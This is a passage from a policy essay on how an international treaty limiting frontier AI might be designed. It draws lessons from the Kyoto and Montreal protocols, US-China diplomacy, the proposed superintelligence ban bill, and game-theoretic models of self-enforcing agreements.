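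Binding China would answer Johnson's objection, but perhaps not that of President Donald Trump, who wants the United States to stay ahead. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) covers a November interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called that lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

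The United States would lose its lead if it and China faced the same cap. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some measure of capability and the best Chinese model scores 90. A common cap of 100 would stop American developers at once and let Chinese developers catch up. A freeze at each country's present level would keep the gap of 10. The United States would prefer the freeze, and China would object that it entrenched the American lead. Kyoto's targets were closer to a freeze, since large emitters kept large allowances.

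Most senators in 1997 only wanted China to carry a comparable burden, which is easier to satisfy than a demand for a permanent lead. But the Trump administration's position may not be fixed. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on September 3, 2026, and introduced it later that month. The bill, a proposed domestic law rather than a treaty, would permanently prohibit superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

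The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. But the American ban would not depend on the success of those efforts, so it would fail the first Byrd-Hagel test as clearly as Kyoto did.

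Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it does not address China.

Only some of the critics' objections to the bill concern China. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argued that China would not stop just because the United States did. It also said that a ban would sacrifice medical advances, productivity and lower costs for families, and that many of the most serious risks were speculative. If China accepted the same ban, that would answer only the first objection.

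Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, is closer to the sponsors. His *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes "a permanent, unilateral ban". He prefers a rule that would allow more capable systems once developers had shown an independent authority that they could control them. China's participation would make the ban less unilateral, but it would still be permanent.

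A third critic thinks the bill is far broader than its name suggests. It would prohibit any system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can do this. On that reading, the bill would outlaw models already in use, and American companies would lose products they depend on. Kyoto would have forced deep cuts on the United States, but it would have given the country a decade's notice and let it buy credits.

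The bill has little chance of passing Congress. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the ban, but that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. The milder bills would require developers to publish their safety plans, set up government testing or require a "kill switch" in powerful models, but none would cap what a company may develop.

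Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a different way to deal with China in December 2026, when she called for an immediate pause on advanced AI models, new data centers, and chip sales to China (Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). Pausing chip sales would slow China without its consent, which the United States could not do with Chinese coal plants in 1997. But it would not bind China to any limit, and it would give China more reason to see the American pause on AI development as part of an effort to contain it.

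### Objections that would remain with China bound

Cost would remain the most important American objection. AI investment has become a large part of the country's growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that without spending on information-processing equipment and software, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. A limit on frontier training would cost much less than this suggests, since the United States imports much of the equipment and many data centers run models that already exist. Still, a senator could easily find a figure to support a claim of "serious harm."

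A cap on new training would also affect people differently than Kyoto, which would have raised the price of energy that households and factories already used. The cap would leave finished models in service, so most people would lose future improvements rather than something they already have. Investors would notice sooner because they have paid for data centers expecting those improvements, and their losses could be large if a government announced a cap suddenly.

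Many opponents also doubt the danger, as most of the Republican speakers did in 1997. In September 2026 Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and Trump called the issue a "hoax". Yet Republicans are less united than they were on climate. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina disputed the word "hoax", though he wanted industry to lead on regulation. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have a bill for government tests that would assess, among other things, the risk of losing control of a model. Supporters of testing may not support a limit, but a testing program could produce the evidence that skeptics lack.

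Inspection is harder because some people demand it and others would refuse it. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Few senators would believe China's promises without inspections, but inspecting Chinese data centers would almost certainly require inspecting American ones too. In 1997 Chuck Hagel objected to a UN body that could inspect or shut down American companies, and Trump now opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

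Kyoto's penalties applied to states, not companies, so Hagel's fear did not come true. But this is weak reassurance for AI, because inspectors would need to learn much more about a training run than Kyoto's reviewers did about a power station.

Countries other than the United States and China are a smaller problem at first, because they have so little of the world's AI computing power. An American senator could reasonably ignore them in the first year, but would want to know what happens when one of them catches up. A treaty between the United States and China alone would not limit that country, but a treaty covering any state above a threshold of computing power would.

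### Would China accept the rank of a leader?

Trump and Xi have discussed AI at three meetings in 2026 without agreeing to limit its development. The first, in Beijing in May, produced nothing on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Officials had held a first AI dialogue by the time the two leaders met in Washington in September. That summit led to a channel for handling AI incidents, but *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs.

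Xi sounded more willing than Trump to accept restrictions. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reported that he said in Washington that "we have both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control. The 1992 climate convention also linked responsibility to capability, so Xi's statement comes close to accepting the reason for leading states to act, but it did not commit China to any limit. Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean without new guardrails.

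Trump and Xi made little further progress on AI in Shenzhen on November 19. China's official account of the AI talks was a single line about coordination, security risks and human control, which Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, found disappointing. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions. That would restrict how armies use AI but not what laboratories may build. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

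China's proposals are mostly about access to AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or political system, and opposed exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. It would be awkward for China to sign a treaty with the United States that classed them both as leaders, because China has spoken for the countries that fear exclusion.

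A statement on trade suggests a way around this. In September 2025 Li announced that China would not seek new special treatment in current or future negotiations at the World Trade Organization, where developing countries can claim easier terms. Fortune (2025) said this removed a point of contention with the United States. But China kept its status as a developing country. Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025) reported a Chinese delegate's view that the decision showed the commitment of "a major developing country".

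China's climate record is similar. It chose its own targets in 2014 and 2025, and neither put it on a list of developed countries. So China would probably be more willing to accept an AI limit defined by capability than one defined by a list of "leading states". This is an inference from trade and climate commitments, which did not require China to give up military power.

Arms control is a less encouraging precedent. In 2019 and 2020 the first Trump administration pressed China to join its nuclear talks with Russia, and China refused because its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. China could make the same argument about AI, since it has about a seventh as much computing power as the United States. The argument would be weaker than it was for warheads, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

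China would also probably ask for better access to chips. It has long criticized American export controls, and on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten them with measures covering chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. In China's view, the United States already limits Chinese AI and now wants China to agree to a second limit. But Washington would see relaxing the controls as giving up its lead before anyone had verified China's compliance. Kyoto's negotiators didn't face this problem, because no state bound by the protocol was restricting China's supply of coal or steel.

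American critics overstate their case when they say that China will never restrain its developers. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, which found that only 3.6 percent had a published safety report by mid-September 2026. But since then Tencent has published an 81-page report with outside evaluations, and Moonshot has reduced the hacking ability of its newest model. The Chinese government plans a law covering the full life cycle of AI, and its September policy framework lists loss of control as a risk. China can reverse these steps by itself, as it can its carbon market. They make a domestic limit more plausible, but don't show that China would let another government hold it to one.

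### States further behind

India is the most important of the states that a leader-first treaty would not bind at first. It used the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 to promote wider access. Britain had called the first summit in the series, in 2023, the AI Safety Summit, but India called its own the AI Impact Summit. Its seven themes included safe and trusted AI as well as access to computing power, data and models. At the UN that September, India's foreign minister defended every nation's right to develop its own models. This suggests that India would judge limits on the leaders by their effect on its own access, though it does not amount to opposition to such limits.

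India would probably prefer a limit that binds only the leading states and never extends to others, because it could keep advancing while they stood still. An American senator would want the limit to extend to countries like India later, because that would make the limit on the United States tolerable. The condition for extending the limit would therefore be the most contested part of the treaty.

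The Kyoto record suggests that states may resist a rule that would bind them once they cross a threshold, even if they are far from reaching it. In 2008 India and the other developing countries rejected such rules, partly to keep their bloc together, although a threshold based on emissions per person could have left India exempt to this day. If an AI treaty bound China from the start, India would have no shared exemption with China to defend. China might even join the United States in asking for a threshold that would bind other states later, since it would also face competition from the third-ranked state.

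States that want a share in writing the rules would still object to a treaty that two powers drafted between themselves. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that is open to every state, but it covers only non-military AI and cannot set limits. A voice in the rules may be necessary to get states' consent, but it was not enough under Kyoto, where the exempt states had votes and committee seats and still refused to take on limits.

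States that are behind could also lose from a limit on the leaders. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A country that builds its services on free Chinese models gets each improved model without paying to train it. If a treaty stopped Chinese developers from releasing stronger models, it would indirectly limit that country too, even if the country hadn't signed it.

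Oil exporters made a similar complaint about Kyoto. Saudi Arabia and other members of OPEC, the oil producers' group, had no emission limits. They demanded compensation because they expected to lose income when the bound states burned less oil. Under Article 3(14) of the Protocol, industrialized states only have to try to minimize such harm.

The Gulf states could make that complaint again about AI. The United Arab Emirates is building a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and a state-backed Emirati fund has invested in OpenAI. A limit on American developers could reduce the return on both, though it could also bring business to the Gulf if the developers moved their training there. But the campus relies on American chips that need export licenses, so the Emirates could not easily host work that Washington wanted to stop. Judging by these investments,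 the Emirates would probably prefer a treaty that limits training but not the sale of AI services, though they have not announced such a policy.

The European Union was the most willing of Kyoto's large bound parties, but in AI it would be among the followers. Its AI Act already puts extra safety duties on American, Chinese and European developers alike if they offer models in Europe that were trained with more than 10^25 operations. The EU could hardly call a capability threshold unfair in principle. But it also wants to catch up. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI, and France announced €109 billion in private investment. European governments might support a threshold high enough to leave their own developers room to grow, much as Australia and Norway proposed Kyoto formulas that suited them.

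At a US-hosted meeting in September 2026, all 20 members of the G20 endorsed principles that advise against creating regulators specifically for AI, according to Forkast. The principles concern domestic regulation, so they do not rule out a treaty, but governments that endorsed them could cite them against a new international inspectorate.

### Companies and the threat to leave

Unlike the industries that fought Kyoto, the heads of several leading AI companies have asked for more oversight. Cappelletti says Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI disagree with Trump on this. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives had also urged the UN to act. A common limit would let each company slow down without losing customers to the others. It would also protect the companies already in the lead, so their support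 is unlikely to persuade a government that fears entrenching them.

Companies that support oversight in general have still opposed particular laws. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed that bill, but in 2025 California adopted a milder law, which mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco, but these requirements are so light that companies had little reason to move, so their staying can't show how companies would respond to a cap.

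European companies have made the competitiveness argument too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. Companies that are behind risk being hurt more by compliance costs than their larger American rivals. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would threaten them less, at least until they built such models themselves.

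The forecasts of 1997 are a poor guide to how seriously to take such warnings, because the United States never had the limit they assumed. One forecast was that every American primary aluminum plant could close by 2010. The country had more than 20 of these plants in 1997 and only about nine in operation in 2010, even without a Kyoto limit. If the Senate had approved the treaty, many people would have blamed it for those closures.

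The warnings were partly right about Europe and Japan, which did have limits, since some production probably moved abroad. The recent claims about AI are harder to test than those of 1997. Johnson and ITIF both warned of losing ground to China, but neither estimated how much business would leave or how quickly.

How easily companies could leave depends on what the law restricts. *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop such construction in the United States until Congress passed safety legislation. A developer could still rent or build data centers abroad. But to escape a law that covered its training everywhere, it would have to move its headquarters, staff and ownership.

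## Which treaty designs could answer those objections?

Treaty design can do a lot to answer the objection that competitors remain unbound, but much less to answer the objection that a limit costs too much. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, illustrates both points. It bound rich states first and developing states later, paid for the developing states' compliance, and has almost eliminated the chemicals it bans. But those chemicals had affordable substitutes, which kept the cost of the limits down. An economic theory of treaties helps explain why Montreal kept its members when Kyoto did not.

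### When does a treaty enforce itself?

No government can force another to join a treaty or stay in it, so the economist Scott Barrett asked which treaties states would find it in their own interest to keep. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he concluded from two models that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the problem.

*Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) sets out a simpler model of Barrett's. Suppose ten identical states can each restrain themselves. Restraint costs a state 5.5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. No state will act alone, because it would gain 1 and lose 5.5. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 5.5, so each is better off by 4.5.

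Suppose six states sign a treaty. Each member gains 6 − 5.5 = 0.5, while each outsider gains the full 6. If one member left, the other five would each get 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, so they would stop complying too. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 0.5, so each member has reason to stay. A seventh state would get 1.5 by joining but gets 6 by staying out, so it stays out.

The stable number of members is the cost rounded up to a whole number. The table shows what this means for ten states.

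| Cost of restraint | Stable number of members | Total gain under the treaty | Total gain if all ten act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When restraint demands little of each state, three of the ten states can make a treaty worthwhile for themselves, and the other seven can rely on them. All ten join only when acting together barely benefits them. Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) concludes more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can hold about 200 countries together only if the gains from cooperation are small.

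More elaborate versions predict similarly little cooperation. The UN's food agency, FAO, describes one in which ten states also choose how much to restrain themselves. Three of them sign, which raises the total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites a proof that, under common assumptions about costs and benefits, a treaty will have at most four members no matter how many countries there are.

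Karp and Simon think this pessimism depends on a fragile assumption, made in most of these models, that the cost of each further cut rises at a steady or increasing rate. If a new technology makes a whole range of cuts cost about the same, a treaty of any size can be stable.

In theory, a limit that binds only a few leading states can hold if each believes that its own exit would lead the others to quit. But the better the treaty works, the less reason outsiders have to join. When the United States left Kyoto, the other bound states carried on and made concessions to Russia and Japan to save the treaty. The simple model leaves out this kind of bargaining.

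### Where the model fails for AI

The states in the model are identical, but two real states have most of the computing power for AI. A treaty between those two could therefore cover most AI activity, and each would know that if it left, the other would stop complying.

The model also assumes that outsiders enjoy the treaty's benefits without harming its members. In AI, they could take members' business or catch up with them. Suppose that in the ten-state example each outsider takes business worth 0.2 from every member. With four outsiders, each of the six members loses 0.8, which turns its gain of 0.5 into a loss of 0.3. The treaty then needs a seventh member, which leaves three outsiders and gives each member a gain of 7 − 5.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. Such leakage can therefore make a treaty among the leaders alone unworkable, while a slightly larger one would still hold.

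Rivalry changes the problem more fundamentally, because a state may gain more by racing ahead than by keeping to the treaty. Suppose the United States and China each gain 3 if both restrain themselves and nothing if neither does, while a state that restrains itself alone loses 10. If racing ahead alone would gain a state only 2, neither has a reason to cheat as long as it trusts the other. If it would gain 5, both are tempted to cheat even if they trust each other. President Trump's talk of winning superintelligence suggests that he would put the gain much higher. Inspections can reduce it if each state expects its rival to catch cheating early and respond.

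Barrett argued in 1998 that deterring states from staying out of an agreement is harder than making members comply. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, points out that compliance can be harder, because a member can cheat at any time and the others will keep their promises until they notice. Cheating is the greater worry for a treaty between two military rivals, because a secret training run might succeed before anyone detects it.

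### A grace period with money and a trade ban

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, at first mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. UNEP's *Article 5*, in its original wording, let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year delay the controls by ten years, as long as it did not exceed that level during the delay. Americans were then using more than three times as much per person.

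China and India joined only after rich states agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch to other chemicals; the delay alone had not been enough. Donors and recipients each hold seven seats on the executive committee of the resulting Multilateral Fund. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out its projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. The amended treaty also protects a developing country that cannot comply because the promised money or technology did not arrive. Once the country notifies the secretariat, the other parties cannot start proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter.

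The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. The parties could exempt a non-member that met the same controls and reported its data. A member that refused the controls on a newly added chemical was treated as a non-member for that chemical. Japan and Russia faced no such trade bans when they refused a second Kyoto limit.

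In the ten-state example, a state that stays out while the others carry on gains 4.5, because it avoids a cost of 5.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own restraint. A trade penalty of 5 on every outsider would therefore bring in all ten. But members also lose trade when they impose a ban, so the threat works only if outsiders believe the members will carry it out. Montreal's threat was believable because the members included nearly all the large producers.

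The Montreal Protocol has had much better results than Kyoto. Every country has joined, and UNEP's *scientific assessment ozone layer depletion 2022* confirmed that nearly 99 percent of the banned substances had been phased out. *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* (Wang, 2026), citing the World Meteorological Organization's latest bulletin, reported that the 2025 ozone hole over Antarctica was the fourth or fifth smallest since 1992.

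The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with space debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). An AI limit that exempted some kinds of training, such as training for military research, could develop a similar gap.

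### What the Senate accepted in 2022

The Montreal Protocol also offers a direct test of whether American senators will accept a later deadline for China. In 2016 governments extended the treaty to HFCs, refrigerants that do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. This extension, the Kigali Amendment, requires the United States to cut its HFC use by 85 percent by 2036 but gives China until 2045 to cut its use by 80 percent.

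The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022 (Congressional Record, 2022). Mitch McConnell, who had asked in 1997 why exempt countries would ever agree to limits later, voted for it. China had already agreed to the dates for its own limits under Kigali, so nobody had to persuade it later. The vote is the strongest evidence that a treaty binding the leading states first can pass the Senate.

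The economic cost was also unusually easy to accept, because Congress had already ordered the same reduction at home in 2020 and American companies made the substitutes. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, told the Senate that American exports would increase "while China will lose out". The treaty therefore passed the second Byrd-Hagel test, on economic harm, and came close to passing the first. A cap on frontier AI would be harder to accept on economic grounds, because companies would have no comparable substitute to sell.

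Even so, China's status drew almost as much attention as the vote itself. Senator Mike Lee's office complained in *The Kigali Amendment Places America at a Competitive Disadvantage* that China would get ten extra years and money from a $4.5 billion fund whose largest contributor was the United States. Lee and a colleague proposed a declaration that China is not a developing country, and the Senate adopted it 96 to 0, according to Cooling Post's *US seeks to end China’s developing country status*. The Senate also required the government to seek China's removal from the treaty's list of developing countries.

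The government tried in 2023, but China and its supporters kept the proposal off the agenda. Senator John Barrasso's office says China has received nearly $1.4 billion from the fund. Montreal therefore did not solve the problem of reclassifying states as they grow richer, but the problem mattered less than under Kyoto because the states on the list also had binding deadlines.

If Kyoto had copied the ten-year delay, China would have had an emissions limit from 2018. Ten years would be far too long for AI. METR estimates that the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, and at that rate it would double 33 times in ten years. A delay of one or two years might be defensible, as might one that ends when a state reaches a given capability.

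Compensating countries that are behind in AI is a harder problem. Money for a refrigerator factory does not make a country a military rival, but chips, the most valuable thing the leaders could offer, might. A treaty could instead offer finished models and rented computing power, with conditions on their use. That would give India some of the access it wants but leave it dependent on foreign suppliers.

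A chip embargo against states outside the treaty could be as powerful as the Montreal Protocol's trade ban, because so few companies make advanced chips. It would also provoke the complaint that India and South Africa make about the EU's carbon border charge. The Montreal Protocol softened its ban by exempting non-members that complied with its rules. An AI treaty could likewise let its members sell chips to any state that accepted inspections, whether or not that state had signed.

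### A threshold instead of a list

A threshold rule would bind any member that trained a sufficiently powerful model, with no vote on its status. This would prevent a repeat of Annex I, which hardly changed as exempt countries grew. It would suit China, which dislikes being classed as a developed country, and reassure American senators that later competitors would be bound too. Kyoto's record suggests that countries behind in AI would resist the rule, since developing countries rejected every such rule in 2008.

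Whether a treaty binds the leading states first depends on where governments set its threshold. Most AI proposals base the threshold on training compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals and lists thresholds that differ by a factor of up to 10,000, from 10^21 operations, suggested by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI.

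A treaty that used the lowest of these thresholds would restrict universities and small companies everywhere, since OpenAI used about 300 times that much compute to train GPT-3 in 2020. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered the United Arab Emirates in 2023, when an institute in Abu Dhabi used more than three times that much to train Falcon 180B. Only a threshold close to the frontier would bind the leaders first, but it would leave much risky development unrestricted.

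The threshold would also have to fall as developers learned to do more with less computation. Miotti and Wasil would have governments review it at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. Suppose it starts at 10^26 and falls by two-thirds a year. After four years it would be about 1.2 × 10^24, and a country could need permission to repeat the training run that Abu Dhabi completed in 2023. The tighter rule would bind that country even if it had not caught up with the leaders. For the treaty to be fair, followers would have to be warned of this before they signed.

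Kyoto required a state's written consent to any change in its limit, which would be far too slow for AI. The Montreal Protocol lets a two-thirds majority tighten the controls on a chemical it already covers, and the decision binds every party, even those that voted against it. The majority must include most of the developing countries and most of the others. A similar rule for AI would give followers the influence over the rules that Barbados asked for, without giving each of them a veto. But the United States and China are unlikely to let other states outvote them on AI.

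### Waiting for named rivals

Kyoto entered into force without the United States because other industrialized states could reach the required 55 percent of emissions. UNEP's *Article 16* shows that Montreal set a harder test, requiring at least 11 ratifications from states with two-thirds of consumption worldwide, not just among rich states. Montreal still entered into force in January 1989, less than 16 months after its adoption.

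A rule that the treaty starts once states with a set percentage of computing power ratify it would work badly for AI. China has only about a tenth of the computing power, so the other states could meet even a 75 percent threshold without it. The treaty would have to name the United States and China and take effect only when both had ratified it. Neither would be bound alone, which answers House Speaker Mike Johnson's objection. The treaty could also suspend the limits if either state left, so that neither could leave and still benefit from the other's restraint.

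If a treaty cannot start without a particular state, that state can demand concessions and still delay. Once Kyoto could not start without Russia, Russia won almost double its original allowance for forests and still waited three years to ratify. Requiring ratification by more named states makes this problem worse. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and 30 years later it still has not done so. An AI treaty should therefore name as few states as possible, probably only two.

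With automatic suspension, a single American election could end the AI limit, whereas Kyoto and the Paris Agreement both survived American withdrawals. Without it, the remaining state would stay bound while its main rival developed AI without limits, and no government is likely to promise that.

### Fixed terms and a way out

A fixed term lets governments accept a limit without accepting it forever. It could also reassure critics of a permanent ban, such as Gary Marcus. Kyoto's terms worked poorly because the limits expired but the exemption for developing countries did not.

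Finke proposes a treaty that would cap training compute for five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If governments could not agree on those conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A state could withdraw earlier on four months' notice, but only because of extraordinary events.

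Among the treaties surveyed, from nuclear arms to ozone, Finke found none that stated what success would allow governments to end it. Writing such a condition for AI is difficult. In one test that Finke describes, paid attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits on AI too soon.

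A treaty's length affects what states do before it expires. Harstad shows that under short climate agreements, a country that invests in clean energy can expect the others to demand larger cuts from it in the next agreement, so it invests less. Long agreements reduce this problem but set limits for years in which nobody can predict the conditions. In AI, a country that turned its training chips to other uses would be in a weaker position if the treaty lapsed, so each side would want to keep its chips ready for training. Finke warns that developers who expected the limit to end would spend the last months preparing to race.

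Harstad also finds that short terms can attract members. If a small coalition offers only a short agreement while other states stay out, the outsiders gain less from free riding because they lose the benefit of the investment that a long agreement would have encouraged. For AI, this would favor a short first agreement between the United States and China, then a longer one once more states had joined.

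The four-month notice period is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements by Finke's count. If no outside state had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw. Canada's exit from Kyoto, just before anyone could rule on its compliance, shows the risk of making withdrawal easy. An AI developer could break the limit in secret, and its government could withdraw when inspectors came close to finding out.

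An AI treaty could respond to a rising outsider by raising the cap for all its members, which would be less drastic than letting them leave. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had a similar provision. A member could build more ships if a non-member's construction threatened its security, and the other members could then build proportionately more. But the naval limits also show how an unequal freeze can fail. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of Britain and the United States. Japan came to see this as a mark of inferiority, gave notice in 1934 and was free of the limits by 1937.

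### Pledges, framework conventions and audits

An agreement on the Paris model would let each state set its own AI limit and report on its compliance. Sixteen AI developers made a similar commitment at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they promised to publish safety frameworks in which each would decide what level of risk was intolerable. A Paris-style agreement could start quickly and include every country, and China has twice shown that it will set itself climate targets. A US president might also be able to join without a Senate vote. But states that choose their own targets tend to choose easy ones. The United States and China could each set a cap above anything their laboratories planned to train, and neither would get any assurance about the other.

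A framework convention would settle aims and institutions first and leave the limits to later protocols. This worked well for the ozone treaties, which began with a convention in Vienna in 1985 and added binding limits in Montreal two years later. Scholefield and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal of this kind by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others. Under it, only an international laboratory could develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop models above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls existed. Governments can often agree on such principles before they agree on numbers, and countries without frontier developers could take part from the beginning.

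The climate convention took the same route much more slowly. Governments adopted it in 1992, but binding limits took effect only in 2005, for a list of countries chosen before anyone knew what the limits would be. An AI convention could avoid choosing countries too early by naming none. To avoid the delay, Finke would apply the cap from the start and have governments use the first term to decide when to relax it. This saves time, but states could no longer join before accepting a limit, which is the main attraction of a framework convention.

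Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty instead. Developers above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Companies whose models passed could continue, so the treaty would cost much less than a fixed cap. Of the AI proposals, it does the most to meet the American objection about cost. It would also treat Indian and American developers the same way.

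It also depends most on the auditors' judgment. Researchers do not yet know how to test models reliably, and Britain's institute has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Kyoto's project credits had a similar weakness, because each credit depended on an estimate that both buyer and seller wanted to be high. A company that has spent billions on a model will want a favorable audit, and its government may want one too.

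The institutes also come mostly from the United States and its partners. When the proposal appeared, the governments that had created them were the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Japan, Singapore and the EU. China would hardly let that network stop its best laboratory, and the Trump administration has rejected international control of AI in any form. If an institute found a serious danger, it would have to stop a training run in progress, and the government concerned could announce its withdrawal the same day.
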